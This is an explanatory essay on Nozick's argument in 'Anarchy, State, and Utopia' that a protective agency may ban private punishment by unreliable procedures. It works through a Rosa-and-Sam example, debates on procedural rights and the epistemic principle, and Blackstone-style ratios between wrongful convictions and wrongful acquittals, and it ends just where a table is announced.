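# Forbidding others to enforce their rights by unreliable procedures, and who judges what is reliable

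## Independents, protective agencies and the right to punish

The problem of prohibiting private enforcement is whether people who live under no government may forcibly stop others from punishing those who wrong them by methods that often pick out the wrong culprit. The version that philosophers still debate comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002). In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) tried to show that a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else, could arise where there was no government without violating anyone's rights. At one stage in this process, a firm that sells protection forbids outsiders to punish its customers by procedures that are unreliable or not known to be reliable. If this ban wrongs the people it restricts, then a state that arises this way begins with a wrong, which is roughly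 what anarchists had long said about the state.

### Locke on punishing without a state

Nozick starts from the state of nature that the English philosopher John Locke (1690) describes in the *Second Treatise of Government*. People in this state have no common authority over them. They are free to act and to use their possessions as they see fit, and they are equal in that no one has jurisdiction over anyone else. But a law of nature, which Locke thinks anyone can find by reasoning, forbids them to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions.

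That law would be useless, Locke argues, if nobody had the power to enforce it. But among equals no one holds a power that the others lack, so if anyone may punish a wrongdoer, everyone may. This is the natural right to punish, and bystanders have it as much as victims do. Locke expected readers to find the doctrine strange and gave them a puzzle to soften them up: by what right does a country punish a foreigner for a crime on its soil? Its legislature never had authority over him, so its magistrates can only be using a power that any person has against any offender. (One can answer that visitors accept a country's laws by entering it, and then the puzzle goes away. The argument from equality survives without it.)

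For Locke, the punisher may do only what calm reason and conscience dictate, in proportion to the offence and for the sake of reparation and restraint. The punishment may be only as severe as needed to make the crime a bad bargain for the offender, give him cause to repent and deter others. Anyone may punish, but only the injured person can claim reparation, though others may help to collect it. A magistrate can therefore let an offender off his punishment but cannot cancel what he owes his victim.

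Locke himself raises the objection that people who judge their own cases will favour themselves and their friends, and that anger will lead them to punish others too harshly. Later in the treatise, he says the state of nature lacks a settled law that people accept as the measure of their disputes, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and enough power to carry out a correct sentence against an offender who resists. He explains that a settled law is lacking, even though reason is supposed to make the law of nature plain, because interest and ignorance keep people from accepting that law as binding in their own cases. He also says that people are too careless in other people's cases as well as too heated in their own, which the usual summary leaves out, so handing the matter to an uninvolved neighbour would not obviously solve the problem.

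This can happen even when people act in good faith. In their introduction to Locke, Essential Scholars (2022) point out that people may use unjust force while believing they are enforcing the law of nature, and that others who anticipate this may make hasty, bad judgments themselves. Nozick describes how this leads to feuds in which each side overestimates the harm it has suffered and sees each punishment by the other as a new injury. These feuds have no reliable stopping point, because neither side can be sure that the other has given up its claim.

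Locke's remedy is civil society, in which every member gives up private judgment and the power to punish. The community becomes umpire, through standing rules that are the same for all and judges to whom anyone can appeal. On Locke's view, giving the job to a more powerful judge is not enough if that judge is also biased. An absolute monarch decides quarrels between his subjects well enough, but nobody can decide a quarrel between a subject and the monarch, so those two remain in the state of nature with respect to each other. Locke compares accepting such a ruler for safety's sake to guarding against polecats and foxes while being content to be eaten by lions. The subject is worse off than before, because he has lost even the liberty to judge and defend his own right.

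The remedy also depends on consent. Nozick notes that Locke lets people withhold it, so some may stay in the liberty of the state of nature while most of their neighbours leave. Nozick then asks what those neighbours may do about a person who stays outside and keeps her power to punish them.

### Rights as limits, and groups without new rights

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Under the rival view, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights", people should act to minimize the total of rights violations, weighted by seriousness. If a mob were burning down a neighbourhood in rage at a crime, punishing a man known to be innocent might calm it and prevent many worse violations. A utilitarian of rights would have to approve of the punishment, but Nozick rejects it because the innocent man has only one life, and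 nothing that other people gain compensates him for losing it.

This means Nozick cannot use the easiest defence of the ban, which is that fewer innocent people might suffer if amateurs left punishment to professionals. Whoever stops an amateur uses force against her in particular, and must explain why that is permissible given what she is doing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, a right in the usual sense combines two things: its holder has no duty to refrain from the act, and other people have a duty not to interfere. On this reading, the natural right to punish means that a person does no wrong in punishing the guilty and that everyone else must let her do it. A defender of the ban has to show that at least one of these claims has an exception. Nozick admits that he has no precise theory of where such rights come from. The entry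 describes his remarks about people having separate lives as the beginnings of one, suggestive but well short of compelling. This is a serious gap in the book, but it perhaps matters less for the argument about the ban, since the anarchist whom Nozick wants to answer already believes in these rights.

Joining with others does not give the defender any new rights either. A protective agency is a firm or association that defends its clients' rights and settles claims against them, and a client is a person who has transferred the enforcement of his or her rights to it. On Nozick's account, the agency has only the powers its clients transfer, and each power must trace back to individuals who could have exercised it alone in the state of nature. People can pool their rights, so if one person may do D and another may do E, together they may do whatever consists of D and E. Pooling does not create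 a right that was in none of the parts. This would be different if individuals had rights of the form "you may do this provided 51 percent of the others agree", but Nozick says that nobody has such rights.

Nozick notes an awkward consequence of his view. Suppose many people enforce their own rights, each so rarely that no one need fear any one of them, but their combined risk endangers everyone. A government would license some and forbid the rest. Nozick grants that other people may act against the combined risk, but no agency, however strong, may choose which enforcers can continue, because none of its clients ever had the right to make that choice.

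Nozick discusses one principle that would break the rule. He takes it from the philosophers Herbert Hart and John Rawls, who held that when people restrict their own liberty under the rules of a just scheme that benefits everybody, those who have enjoyed the benefits owe the same restraint in return. If the others may also enforce that debt, then neighbours who had agreed on a scheme for limiting private punishment could impose it on a holdout who never agreed to anything. Nozick replies with an example in which your neighbours, 364 other adults, set up a public address system and assign each person one day a year to play records and tell stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it, and after 138 days your turn comes. He thinks you plainly don't have to give up the day, since you might rather have had neither the entertainment nor the duty. Similarly, he argues that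 someone may not throw books into your house and then demand payment for them.

The story works well when the benefit is entertainment. It seems to me weaker when the benefit is protection against wrongful punishment, which hardly anyone would prefer to do without. Nozick allows that some amended version of the principle might escape his examples, but he doubts it would be simple enough to be useful. Within his argument, an agency may still stop a punisher only where its client could rightfully have stopped her alone or appointed a friend to do it.

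### From several agencies to a minimal state

In Nozick's account, friends and neighbours at first answer each other's calls for help. This keeps everyone permanently on duty and lets quarrelsome members keep drawing the others into their disputes, so people hire specialists, and firms begin to sell protection along with a procedure for deciding who is in the right. When clients of two agencies clash and the agencies reach different verdicts, one agency may keep winning and draw away the other's clients, each may win near its own base so that the territory divides, or the two may fight evenly until they agree on a common court of appeal. Any of these outcomes leaves nearly everybody in an area under a single system, because a protection policy is worth little if the neighbours have bought a stronger one. The strongest agency in a territory is its dominant agency. It does not yet look like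 a state, since some people still enforce their own rights and only those who pay get protection. If it forbids everyone else to use force, except in immediate self-defence, but still protects only paying clients, it becomes what Nozick calls an ultraminimal state. Once it also protects the people it has stopped from enforcing their rights, it is a minimal state, which can arise without anyone intending it or any general agreement to found it.

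The court of appeal is a weak point in this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Childs in 1977 and Mack in 1978 that agencies sharing a court may keep competing, and that a federation of competitors may not be unified enough to count as one state. This matters less to an outsider who wants to punish an agency's client, since she faces the federation's combined strength either way.

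The individualist anarchist objects when the agency starts to forbid others to punish. States punish people who violate rights, so they concede that such punishment can be legitimate. The anarchist then asks what right a private person violates by punishing a real offender that the state does not violate by doing the same. If there is none, punishing her for it violates her own rights, and the monopoly is immoral however it behaves afterwards. The economist Murray Rothbard, whose conversation first interested Nozick in this kind of anarchism, also objected to taxation. Reference works disagree about whether Nozick's minimal state levies taxes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* has him permitting taxes for police, courts and an army, while the Stanford entry says his minimal state levies none and only some careless wording suggests otherwise. Nozick does compare the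 minimal state to a voucher scheme paid for out of tax revenue. On either reading, the agency owes protection to outsiders only because it has forbidden them to protect themselves.

### Rosa and Sam

Suppose Rosa lives among the clients of a dominant protective agency but has not joined one herself. Nozick calls such a person an independent. One night somebody breaks into her workshop and steals her savings. A neighbour tells her he saw a man of Sam's build in the lane, and she learns that Sam, who was short of money last week, has just paid off a debt. She concludes that Sam robbed her, and she means to take the money back and then lock him up for a month. Locke calls the first reparation and the second punishment. Sam, a client of the agency, denies everything and calls for help, and only he knows whether he did it.

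A procedure of justice is any method for determining whether someone is guilty and what punishment or compensation is due. Locke would easily have seen weaknesses in Rosa's procedure, since she is victim, investigator, judge and jailer. Yet if Sam is the thief and a month is not too much, she is only exercising a right that Locke gives to everyone. If Sam is guilty, he also had no obvious right to escape just punishment, and so no obvious right of that kind to transfer to his agency.

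The agency might try to avoid Rosa. Nozick imagines clients closing their land to anyone who will not give up private punishment, which would leave the agency's territory full of holes, like Swiss cheese, where independents such as Rosa live. This fails against independents who can strike across a boundary. Alternatively, the agency might let Rosa go ahead, investigate afterwards, and punish her only if she took the wrong man or went too far. This policy has the strong advantage of interfering with nobody who turns out to be right. But by the time anyone checks, Sam may be badly injured or dead. Clients will therefore want a stronger policy, in which the agency announces that it will punish anyone who punishes a client without first establishing his guilt by a particular sort of procedure, whether or not she could have established it.

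Rosa replies to the agency that Sam deserves this, that she has every right to do it, and that it is not her fault if the agency doesn't know that. Nozick takes the reply seriously and notes that, on the same grounds, she could demand that Sam himself stop struggling. And if the agency punishes her for punishing a man who really did rob her, she would seem to be within her rights to fight back.

Before the agency may stop Rosa, it has to say what wrong she does if Sam is guilty. Nozick's answer, based on what he calls the epistemic principle, depends on what she knows rather than on what Sam did. The agency also has to say how bad a procedure must be before it may forbid it. Nozick counts the risk of punishing an innocent person, or of punishing a guilty one too much, but he gives the agency no ground for complaint if a procedure merely lets many thieves go free. Every procedure, including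 the agency's own, convicts some innocent people, so the existence of a risk is not enough to settle which procedures the agency may forbid. If Rosa has never punished anyone before, there is no record to judge her by, and the agency must decide whether it may stop her because it does not know how reliable her procedure is.

If the agency does stop Rosa, she has lost both her savings and her means of getting them back. What does the agency owe her for that under Nozick's principle of compensation, and who should answer all these questions? The agency is Sam's paid defender. It can enforce its own answers because it is the strongest party, a position Nozick calls a de facto monopoly, but Locke's complaint about people who judge their own cases seems to apply to the agency at least as well as it applies to Rosa.

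## Showing that an unreliable punisher does wrong

If Sam is innocent, Rosa wrongs him by locking him up, and his agency may stop her. It is harder to show that she wrongs him if he did rob her. He then deserves the month locked up, and her only fault is that she identified him on weak evidence. She would have locked up the same guilty man even if she had found his name by reading tea leaves.

Nozick offers two ways to show that Rosa still acts wrongly. Sam may have a procedural right to have his guilt determined by a reliable and fair procedure. He would have this right even if he were guilty, and his agency could defend it for him. Alternatively, Rosa may have a duty not to punish anyone whose guilt she has not properly established, whatever rights that person has. Nozick says his argument would be easier to make if Sam had the right, but he is not sure that Sam does, so he develops the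 duty to justify the ban without relying on the right.

### What a guilty client can ask of his agency

Nozick concedes that writers in the natural-rights tradition give little guidance on procedural rights where there is no state, though they do not think a person must put up with any procedure at all. His own principle is that people may defend themselves against an unreliable or unfair procedure. Someone who examines a procedure and finds it acceptable must submit to it only in the sense that he may not punish others for using it. He need not take part, because nobody has yet shown that he is guilty, and if he is innocent he may still resist the verdict.

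If Sam has such a right, the ban is easy to justify, because he can authorize his agency to resist Rosa's procedure even if he is guilty. But it is hard to say what the right would protect a guilty man from. Nozick asks whether Sam would be defending himself against "too high a probability of a punishment he deserves". If Sam has no such right, he cannot transfer one to his agency.

The agency does differ from Sam in not knowing whether he did it. Nozick thinks this entitles it to hold Rosa off while it promptly investigates. If it already knows that her procedure is reliable, it must accept her verdict, and if its own inquiry shows that Sam is guilty, it must let her punish him. It may owe Rosa compensation for the delay, which it can recover from Sam because he claimed to be innocent. This gives guilty clients a reason not to lie, but Nozick notes that the charge would also discourage a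 few innocent people who face overwhelming evidence from saying they are innocent. He suggests that the same worry may be why courts don't add a perjury charge when defendants plead innocent and lose.

This protects Sam only temporarily. Suppose Rosa has already locked him up and released him when the agency hears of it, and the agency's inquiry then shows that he was the thief. The agency is no longer ignorant of his guilt, so if it punishes Rosa now, it punishes her for something it would have let her do after a short wait. Punishing her might deter others from guessing at guilt, but Nozick does not rely on that, because a punishment can deter people and still be impermissible.

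### Whether guilty people have procedural rights

*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) traces the dispute to 1969, when the anarchist Roy Childs wrote an open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended a minimal state and condemned starting the use of force. Childs argued that a government that shuts down a peaceful competitor starts the use of force, while one that lets the competitor operate has no monopoly and so is not a government. The agency faces the same dilemma unless Rosa's punishing already wrongs somebody, in which case the agency can say that it is only responding to her.

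Barnett (1977), in *Whither anarchy?*, denies that an unreliable punisher wrongs a guilty person. On his view, a person may defend himself against a procedure if and only if he is innocent, however reliable or unreliable the procedure is. Nozick accepts part of this, since he holds that an innocent person may resist the verdict of a reliable court.

Barnett's rule is simple, but only Sam knows whether he is guilty and so how the rule applies to him. Rosa, the agency and the neighbours must decide what to do without knowing, and a theory of rights for people in a state of nature ought to help them. Barnett could reply that the theory specifies who owes what to whom, and that everybody acts at their own risk. If Rosa locks up the wrong man, she has attacked him and must answer for it, and if the agency shields a thief, it has wronged Rosa. That would be workable, and a careful person would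 have good reason to investigate before acting. But Rosa would have only an incentive to investigate, not a duty, and a reckless person who does not mind the consequences may act without investigating.

The rule also treats guilt as all or nothing. A thief who deserves a month in a locked room does not deserve a year, and Rosa's procedure has to determine the sentence as well as who is guilty. Barnett can easily say that Sam may resist the extra eleven months. But then Sam also has reason to care how Rosa chooses the sentence, because if she chooses it in anger, she risks punishing him more than he deserves. This is probably the most natural complaint for a guilty person to make, and Nozick mentions it in passing when he asks whether the trouble with an unreliable procedure is that it is too likely to "mispunish" him. The complaint does not apply if Rosa decided on a month in advance and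 Sam deserves a month.

Rothbard made a more general objection in his 1977 reply to Nozick, a version of which is available as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He argues that a genuine right only requires other people not to interfere, so Crusoe can hold it against Friday on an otherwise empty island. A right to a low-risk procedure requires skilled people to run the procedure, so he concludes that it cannot be a natural right. This is a problem for Nozick's suggestion that everyone might have a right to the least dangerous known method of establishing guilt, if that means somebody must provide it. But the objection doesn't rule out a right that Rosa not punish Sam on a guess, since she can respect that right by doing nothing.

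Rothbard also cites a regress argument from Paul's *Nozick, Anarchism and Procedural Rights* (1977). If people have a right to certain procedures, they need a procedure for deciding which ones, then a right concerning that procedure, and so on without end. But a procedure can be reliable before anyone has certified it, just as a thermometer can be accurate before anyone has tested it. If Sam's right is only to a procedure that is in fact reliable, there is no regress. Paul's argument has more force against Nozick's further claim that people have a right to be shown that the procedure is reliable. Nozick admits that sincere people may disagree "all the way up the ladder of procedures".

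In a later debate among legal philosophers, Wellman (2015) makes a more careful case against the right. *Procedural Rights* argues that, special circumstances aside, there are no moral rights to judicial procedures. In Wellman's main example, as Adams retells it in *Grounding Procedural Rights*, nobody can solve a robbery in Justland, an otherwise just country. After long public discussion, all ten million citizens vote on whether to punish somebody picked by lottery, and two-thirds approve. The lottery picks Sandra, who, unknown to the others, is the robber. Wellman holds that punishing her violates none of her rights, because she forfeited her right against punishment by committing the robbery. On his view the citizens are still to blame, because blame depends on what people believe, but whether the punishment is permissible depends on the facts.

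Wellman does not deny that a state which has promised its citizens trials can wrong them by withholding one. Adams points out that this might explain why so many people feel even the guilty should get a trial, since they formed their moral reactions in countries whose courts have made that promise. Rosa never made Sam such a promise, so if he has a procedural right against her, he must have it before there are any institutions.

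Wellman also argues from symmetry that, since a flawless trial can still violate the rights of an innocent person whom it convicts, the lack of a trial need not violate the rights of a guilty one. A reply to Wellman, *In Defense of Procedural Rights (or Anyway, Procedural Duties)* (2018), finds no initial appeal in this argument. Guilt and a decent procedure may both be necessary for rightful punishment, in which case punishment that lacks either one is wrong.

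Adams agrees with Wellman that there is no natural right against a second trial for the same crime, because a system that allowed retrials but demanded stronger evidence might convict more guilty people and fewer innocent ones. An agency therefore cannot condemn Rosa just because her procedure lacks some familiar feature of a courtroom. But Adams thinks that people have a right against unreasonable risks of wrongful punishment, and that this gives them a right to institutions that hold trials. This does not help Nozick, because people hold that right against their community as a whole. If a woman has done her share to set up courts, and punishes someone alone because her neighbours did not do theirs, Adams accepts that she does not violate it.

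So Adams adds a second and more controversial right, a right to security, building on work by the philosophers Philip Pettit and Seth Lazar. People have security when others take care not to harm them wrongfully, so that their safety does not depend on luck. In Adams's example, Allie has to demolish a building and does not know that Bruce is inside. If she skips the search and he happens to escape, she has not violated his right to life, but she has denied him security. Calling out quietly from the street would not have been enough either. Punishers harm people on purpose, so Adams thinks they have to check even more carefully that the harm is deserved. The people of Justland would have punished Sandra even if she had been innocent, and Adams argues that she could not forfeit her right against such treatment.

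Rosa would have punished Sam on the same evidence even if he had been innocent. But unlike the voters of Justland, who were indifferent to Sandra's guilt, she believes Sam did it and would presumably let him go if she learned otherwise. She is more like a version of Allie who looks around the entrance hall and decides that the building is empty. On Adams's account that is wrong too, although the complaint seems milder.

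Wellman can ask why a robber who forfeits her liberty does not also forfeit her claim to a careful inquiry. The answer depends on how much an offender forfeits. The philosopher John Simmons, whom Adams quotes, limits the loss to what respectful punishment requires, and on that view Sam can still complain of being punished on a guess. Sam has no such complaint if an offender loses any claim against deserved punishment, however the punisher arrived at it. A theory of punishment can take either view without contradiction. According to the 2018 reply, Wellman says that if he came to believe in procedural rights, he would modify his forfeiture theory rather than abandon it.

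Procedural rights would protect Rosa too, and a defender of the ban should take this into account. In *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, Varden (2009) reads Nozick as relying on compensation to make up for infringing the procedural rights of people who never consented to the agency, and argues that compensation cannot do this.

### Russian roulette

If Sam has no right to a reliable procedure, Nozick needs another reason why Rosa does wrong, and he looks first at the risk she creates. Someone who plays Russian roulette on another person imposes a risk even if the gun does not fire. Nozick says that a person who acts on an unreliable procedure likewise imposes risks on others, whether or not the procedure goes wrong in that case. An agency may treat Rosa as it treats anyone else who does something dangerous.

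What the agency may do depends on whether people would fear the act. Suppose Rosa only takes money as compensation, and people do not fear this because they know they would get it back if she were wrong. Then the agency does nothing if Sam owed her the money, and makes her compensate him fully if he did not. But people do fear being locked up. If private punishers often lock people up on poor evidence, everyone will be afraid, including those who are never locked up and never compensated, so the agency may forbid the practice. Even if such punishment is rare, the agency may punish Rosa if her victim is innocent. Nozick admits that we still need an answer for the case where she acts once, frightens nobody else and punishes a guilty man.

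The comparison with Russian roulette fails when the person punished is guilty. The target in roulette has done nothing to lose his right not to be shot, so shooting at him risks wronging him. Adams, who uses a similar revolver example, notes that the only relevant risk in a penal system is the risk of wrongful punishment. A guilty person facing a deserved penalty is not exposed to that risk.

The agency can reply that Rosa's method endangered other people. She might have locked up any man of Sam's build who had come into money that week, and some of those men may also be clients. They have done nothing to lose their rights, so they could authorize the agency to act whether or not Sam was guilty. This reply works well against somebody who punishes regularly, but less well against Rosa, who has one suspect and means to stop after him, because the other men never learn that they were in danger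 and come to no harm.

### The epistemic principle

Nozick answers the remaining case by arguing that Rosa may not punish Sam because she is in no position to know that he deserves it. We could say either that she has no right to punish him until she knows, or that she has the right but does wrong if she uses it without knowing. Nozick thinks these differ only in terminology, and he chooses the second because, if anything, it makes his argument look less compelling. He compares Rosa to someone who takes an object from a thief without knowing that it was stolen. If everyone has a right to take stolen goods from thieves, the taker does not violate the thief's rights, but still does wrong, because for all the taker knew, the thief owned the object.

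Nozick makes a similar demand of soldiers a few pages earlier. A soldier must find out whether his side's cause is just, and if this is unclear he may not leave the question to his leaders, who will certainly tell him that it is. Nozick does not connect the two passages, but the soldier and the private punisher are in much the same position. Both are about to use force on someone who may not be liable to it, and neither can justify this by saying that the facts might turn out to be on his side.

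Nozick then proposes three versions of the epistemic principle. Let A be the act of locking Sam up, Q be Sam, and C be the condition that Sam is guilty.

1. Suppose that A would violate Q's rights unless C holds. Then nobody may do A without knowing that C holds.
2. Suppose that a person knows that A would violate Q's rights unless C holds. Then that person may not do A without knowing that C holds.
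3. Suppose again that the person knows this. Then that person may not do A without having ascertained that C holds "through being in the best feasible position for ascertaining this".

The first version applies even to people who don't know that anyone's rights are at stake. Suppose a traveller from a place where all bicycles are common property borrows one in a town where they belong to individuals. The first version forbids this, even though she doesn't know that taking the bicycle violates someone's rights unless the owner has agreed. The second version does not forbid it. Rosa, however, certainly knows that punishing a person violates his rights unless he is guilty, and Nozick says everyone may be assumed to know this, which is why he can accept the narrower second version.

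The third version avoids a problem that scepticism raises for the second. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can know such things as who was in a dark lane last night. If knowledge requires ruling out every possible error, no court has ever known that a defendant was guilty, and the second version would forbid all punishment. The third version requires people to put themselves in the best position they can, which they are able to do.

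The third version is sometimes stricter than the second, although Nozick calls it weaker still. Suppose Rosa, who has known Sam for twenty years, woke up and saw his face clearly by lamplight. She knows that he robbed her, so the second version lets her punish him. The third might not, because someone who heard her story, questioned Sam and examined the workshop would be in a better position than she is to find out whether he did it. To get a principle that is never stricter than the second, Nozick would have to let a person act if she either knows that C holds or has ascertained it from the best feasible position.

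Nozick also does not say for whom the position must be feasible. If it is the best that anyone could reach, then only the best-equipped investigator in the territory may ever punish, and the dominant agency would have something close to a monopoly before Nozick had argued for one. If it is the best that Rosa herself could reach, the principle is much fairer to her. She still breaks it, because she could have asked Sam where he was that night, looked for other suspects and put her evidence to a neighbour with no stake in the matter, but did none of these things. But someone on a remote farm may have done everything she can and be in the best position open to her, yet still have only a description to go on and be very likely to punish the wrong person. The principle restrains her only if "ascertained" sets some minimum standard of evidence, and Nozick does not supply one.

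On Wellman's general view, permissibility depends on the facts, which suggests that if Sam is guilty, Rosa is blameworthy but acts permissibly. The 2018 reply reports, however, that Wellman may be willing to accept procedural duties as long as they do not come with procedural rights. This is very close to Nozick's position, on which Rosa has a duty to make sure that Sam is guilty but Sam has no right that she do so. The reply suggests that "ought" may be ambiguous, with one sense that depends on the facts and another that depends on the agent's evidence. Rosa ought to punish Sam in the factual sense, if anyone ought to, but in the evidence-based sense she ought to wait. An agency deciding whether to intervene needs to know whether the evidence-based "ought" is enough to justify force against her.

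### From wrongdoing to punishment

Nozick says that everyone has the right to punish a person who breaks the epistemic principle, but they may use that right only if they have themselves established that she broke it, while in the best position to do so.

This solves the problem of the guilty client, because the agency no longer needs a right from Sam. Every other client may also punish Rosa, and the agency can act on any of their rights. Its inquiry is also easier, because it has to establish how Rosa reached her conclusion, which she may well tell it if asked, and it can do this without first settling whether Sam robbed her. One strange result is that "anyone" includes Sam, who knows that he robbed Rosa and may know that she was guessing, so he could apparently punish his own victim for guessing correctly. Nozick could perhaps say that a thief must first give back what he took, but he does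 not discuss the point.

Nozick moves from "she may not do this" to "others may punish her for it" without giving the argument this step needs. The natural right to punish covers only people who violate rights, and on this account Rosa has violated nobody's. Acting wrongly is not enough to make her punishable either. A man who drinks away his inheritance while an old friend goes hungry may be acting wrongly, but Nozick would not let anyone stop him by force.

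Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, shows why this matters to the anarchist. In his example, Jim breaks Joe's arm without provocation, and Joe may then use force to get the restitution Jim owes him. Roark says that it would be unjust for any third party to prevent this, and that a state would be unjust if it violated even one person's right of this kind while coming into existence. Roark doubts that there is a separate right to punish, so in his view the dispute would mainly concern Rosa's savings. To answer him, Nozick has to show that Rosa's carelessness cancels everyone else's duty to leave her alone.

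One way to fill the gap is to point out that Rosa, unlike the drinker, is using force on another person. Everyone starts with a right against being locked up, and the punisher claims that this right has lapsed in the case at hand. It seems reasonable to require her to establish that claim before she acts on it. Suppose a man fires into a dark tent for no good reason, then learns that the only person inside was a robber lying in wait to kill him. Most people would probably still want to hold the man to account, even though the robber has little to complain about. Rosa is less reckless and means well, so the example supports a lighter penalty for her, but it suggests that a fact nobody knew at the time cannot fully clear someone who used force without knowing it.

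Wellman argues the other side with an example in which Philippa steals twenty dollars from Elizabeth, and Elizabeth, unaware of the theft, later decides to steal from Philippa and happens to take back her own money. Simmons thinks this is still theft. Wellman thinks Elizabeth wrongs nobody, and he asks how a bystander who knew the whole story could justify stopping her. The bystander would have to tell her that the money is hers but that she can't have it because she thinks it isn't. Adams replies that the right to security, as he understands it, covers only essential interests, which losing a small sum of money does not affect. This roughly matches Nozick's distinction between taking compensation, which people need not fear, and locking someone up, which they do fear.

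The example also separates stopping Rosa at Sam's door from punishing her afterwards, though Nozick treats his argument as covering both. The agency can stop her without awkwardness because it doesn't know whether Sam is guilty, and so isn't an informed bystander. But if it punishes her after its own inquiry has confirmed that Sam was the thief, it has to tell her that she will suffer for doing to him exactly what he deserved. That may be defensible, for the reason the man at the tent suggests, but it is much harder to defend than making her wait.

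### Where a ban on risk would stop

Rothbard would not allow the agency even this much. He argues that no one may use force against a person who is not directly engaged in an overt act of aggression. If risk alone can justify force, he sees no stopping point short of a totalitarian state. A government could lock up all the teenagers in a group with a high crime rate and compensate them with good food and playgrounds. It could ban alcohol because drunk people commit more crimes and drive more carelessly, or identify future criminals in primary school. In his view, each person bears the risks of living among others and may insure against them, but may not force anyone else to reduce them.

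These examples count against a ban that rests only on risk and fear, but not in the same way against the epistemic principle, which itself forbids the first and third. Locking up a teenager violates his rights unless he has done something to deserve it, and a government that relies on his group's crime rate has not established that he has. Its procedure resembles Rosa's, since both pick people out by a general description.

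Rosa is also about to use overt force, seizing Sam and locking him in a room, whereas the teenagers were a remote danger. Whether she is committing aggression or punishing it depends on what Sam did, and of the people at the scene, only Sam can be sure of that. Under Rothbard's rule, bystanders should act only against aggressors, but here they cannot tell which of the two is the aggressor. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to decide what people may do when they don't know, which is the question the epistemic principle addresses.

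Rothbard could also object that the principle can cover more than Nozick seems to intend. Driving through a village violates a pedestrian's rights unless the brakes hold, and hardly any driver knows for certain that they will. The second version of the principle might therefore forbid most driving. The third does better, since a driver can have the brakes checked, but it still requires the best feasible check, which nobody does before every journey. Adams accepts a similar point from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, that people cannot have a duty to follow strict procedures whenever they put someone's interests at risk, because nearly everything they do carries some risk. Adams therefore limits the right to security to serious harms. Nozick could limit his principle in the same way, or apply it only to people who harm others on purpose. Either limit would exempt the careful driver and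 still cover Rosa.

Warren, who sympathizes with Rothbard, argues that Nozick's natural rights turn out to be restricted rather than absolute, and that this undermines the whole attempt to justify the state. The epistemic principle does restrict Rosa's right, since it makes her use of it depend on what she was able to find out. But a right to harm other people is unlikely to be absolute. Locke tied the right to punish to conscience, and it is hard to see how a man's build and a debt paid on time could satisfy conscience.

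Rothbard also denies that anyone can measure these risks. He says that probabilities make sense for lotteries and roulette wheels, where the same kind of event recurs, but not for most human actions, so there can be no measurable point at which an activity becomes too risky. He is right that nobody can put an exact figure on Rosa's chance of picking the wrong man. But we can still say that she would have done better to question Sam first, and that reading tea leaves would have been worse. These comparisons are enough to show that she was careless, but an agency that wants to forbid a procedure in advance has to say how much carelessness is too much.

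## Choosing how reliable a procedure must be

On a very strict standard, Rosa is too careless whenever someone knows a safer method than hers. This would follow if people had a right to the least dangerous known procedure, which Nozick takes to be the one least likely to find an innocent person guilty. But anyone can make a procedure less dangerous in this sense by demanding more evidence. An investigator who used to require two witnesses can require three, then four, and each time she will punish fewer innocent people and let more guilty ones go. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) likewise describe a high standard of evidence as protecting innocent defendants but freeing some guilty ones, possibly many. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but with the evidence she already has, the investigator can reduce one only by increasing the other.

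### Two procedures and a coin toss

Suppose 1,000 people are accused of theft, of whom 600 are guilty and 400 are innocent. Procedure A convicts 2 percent of the innocent and acquits 30 percent of the guilty, so it punishes 8 innocent people and frees 180 guilty ones. Procedure B convicts 5 percent of the innocent and acquits 10 percent of the guilty, so it punishes 20 innocent people and frees 60 guilty ones. These figures are made up, and real ones are scarce. In *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) counts more than two dozen studies of false convictions but almost no well-designed studies of false acquittals.

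Replacing B with A spares 12 innocent people and frees 120 more guilty ones, or ten for each innocent person spared. Someone who thinks that punishing one innocent person is exactly as bad as freeing ten guilty people therefore has no reason to prefer either procedure. The total is 8 × 10 + 180 = 260 for A and 20 × 10 + 60 = 260 for B. People who give more weight than that to punishing the innocent should choose A, and people who give less should choose B, even if they all agree on how many errors of each kind the procedures make.

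Tossing a coin for each of the accused would punish 200 innocent people and free 300 guilty ones. Both numbers are higher than under A or B, so the coin is worse whatever weight anyone gives to the two errors. Someone who decides guilt by coin toss can't defend it by saying she cares more than her neighbours about catching thieves, because B catches 540 of them and the coin catches 300. An agency can therefore forbid coin tossing without relying on any view about how bad each error is. But an agency that uses A must rely on such a view to forbid B, and the people who use B may reasonably hold a different one.

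The coin is this easy to reject only if the person could use something better. Suppose she has no means of investigating and can only toss a coin or do nothing. Doing nothing leaves all 600 guilty people unpunished but punishes no innocent ones, so the coin is worse on only one of the two kinds of error. Somebody who thought the two errors equally bad would prefer the coin. Most people would probably still object to punishing 200 innocent people in order to catch 300 thieves, but their objection would rest on the value judgment that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go unpunished. If an agency offered to run B for her, the coin would again be worse on both kinds of error.

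### Blackstone's ten and its rivals

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Nozick discusses maxims of the general form "it is better for *m* guilty people to go free than for *n* innocent people to be punished", and points out that each sets an upper limit. Someone who accepts ten and no more thinks that sparing one innocent person does not justify freeing eleven guilty people. *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2018) makes a similar point about Blackstone, reading his ratio partly as a reminder that unlimited protection for defendants might get in the way of convicting the guilty.

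Ten is only one of the numbers that have been proposed. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997) collects others, including five from the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, twenty from the chief justice John Fortescue in 1471, and ninety-nine from Thomas Starkie's nineteenth-century book on evidence. Teichman (2018) quotes Benjamin Franklin's hundred and the medieval philosopher Maimonides' thousand. American courts also differ. Volokh finds rulings for one in Louisiana, ten in Georgia, ninety-nine in New Mexico and a hundred in Oklahoma. Much of his article is humorous, but these differences would decide between A and B if anyone took the numbers literally.

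The table shows the totals when one punished innocent person counts as 5, 10, 20 or 100 unpunished guilty people. Lower totals are better.

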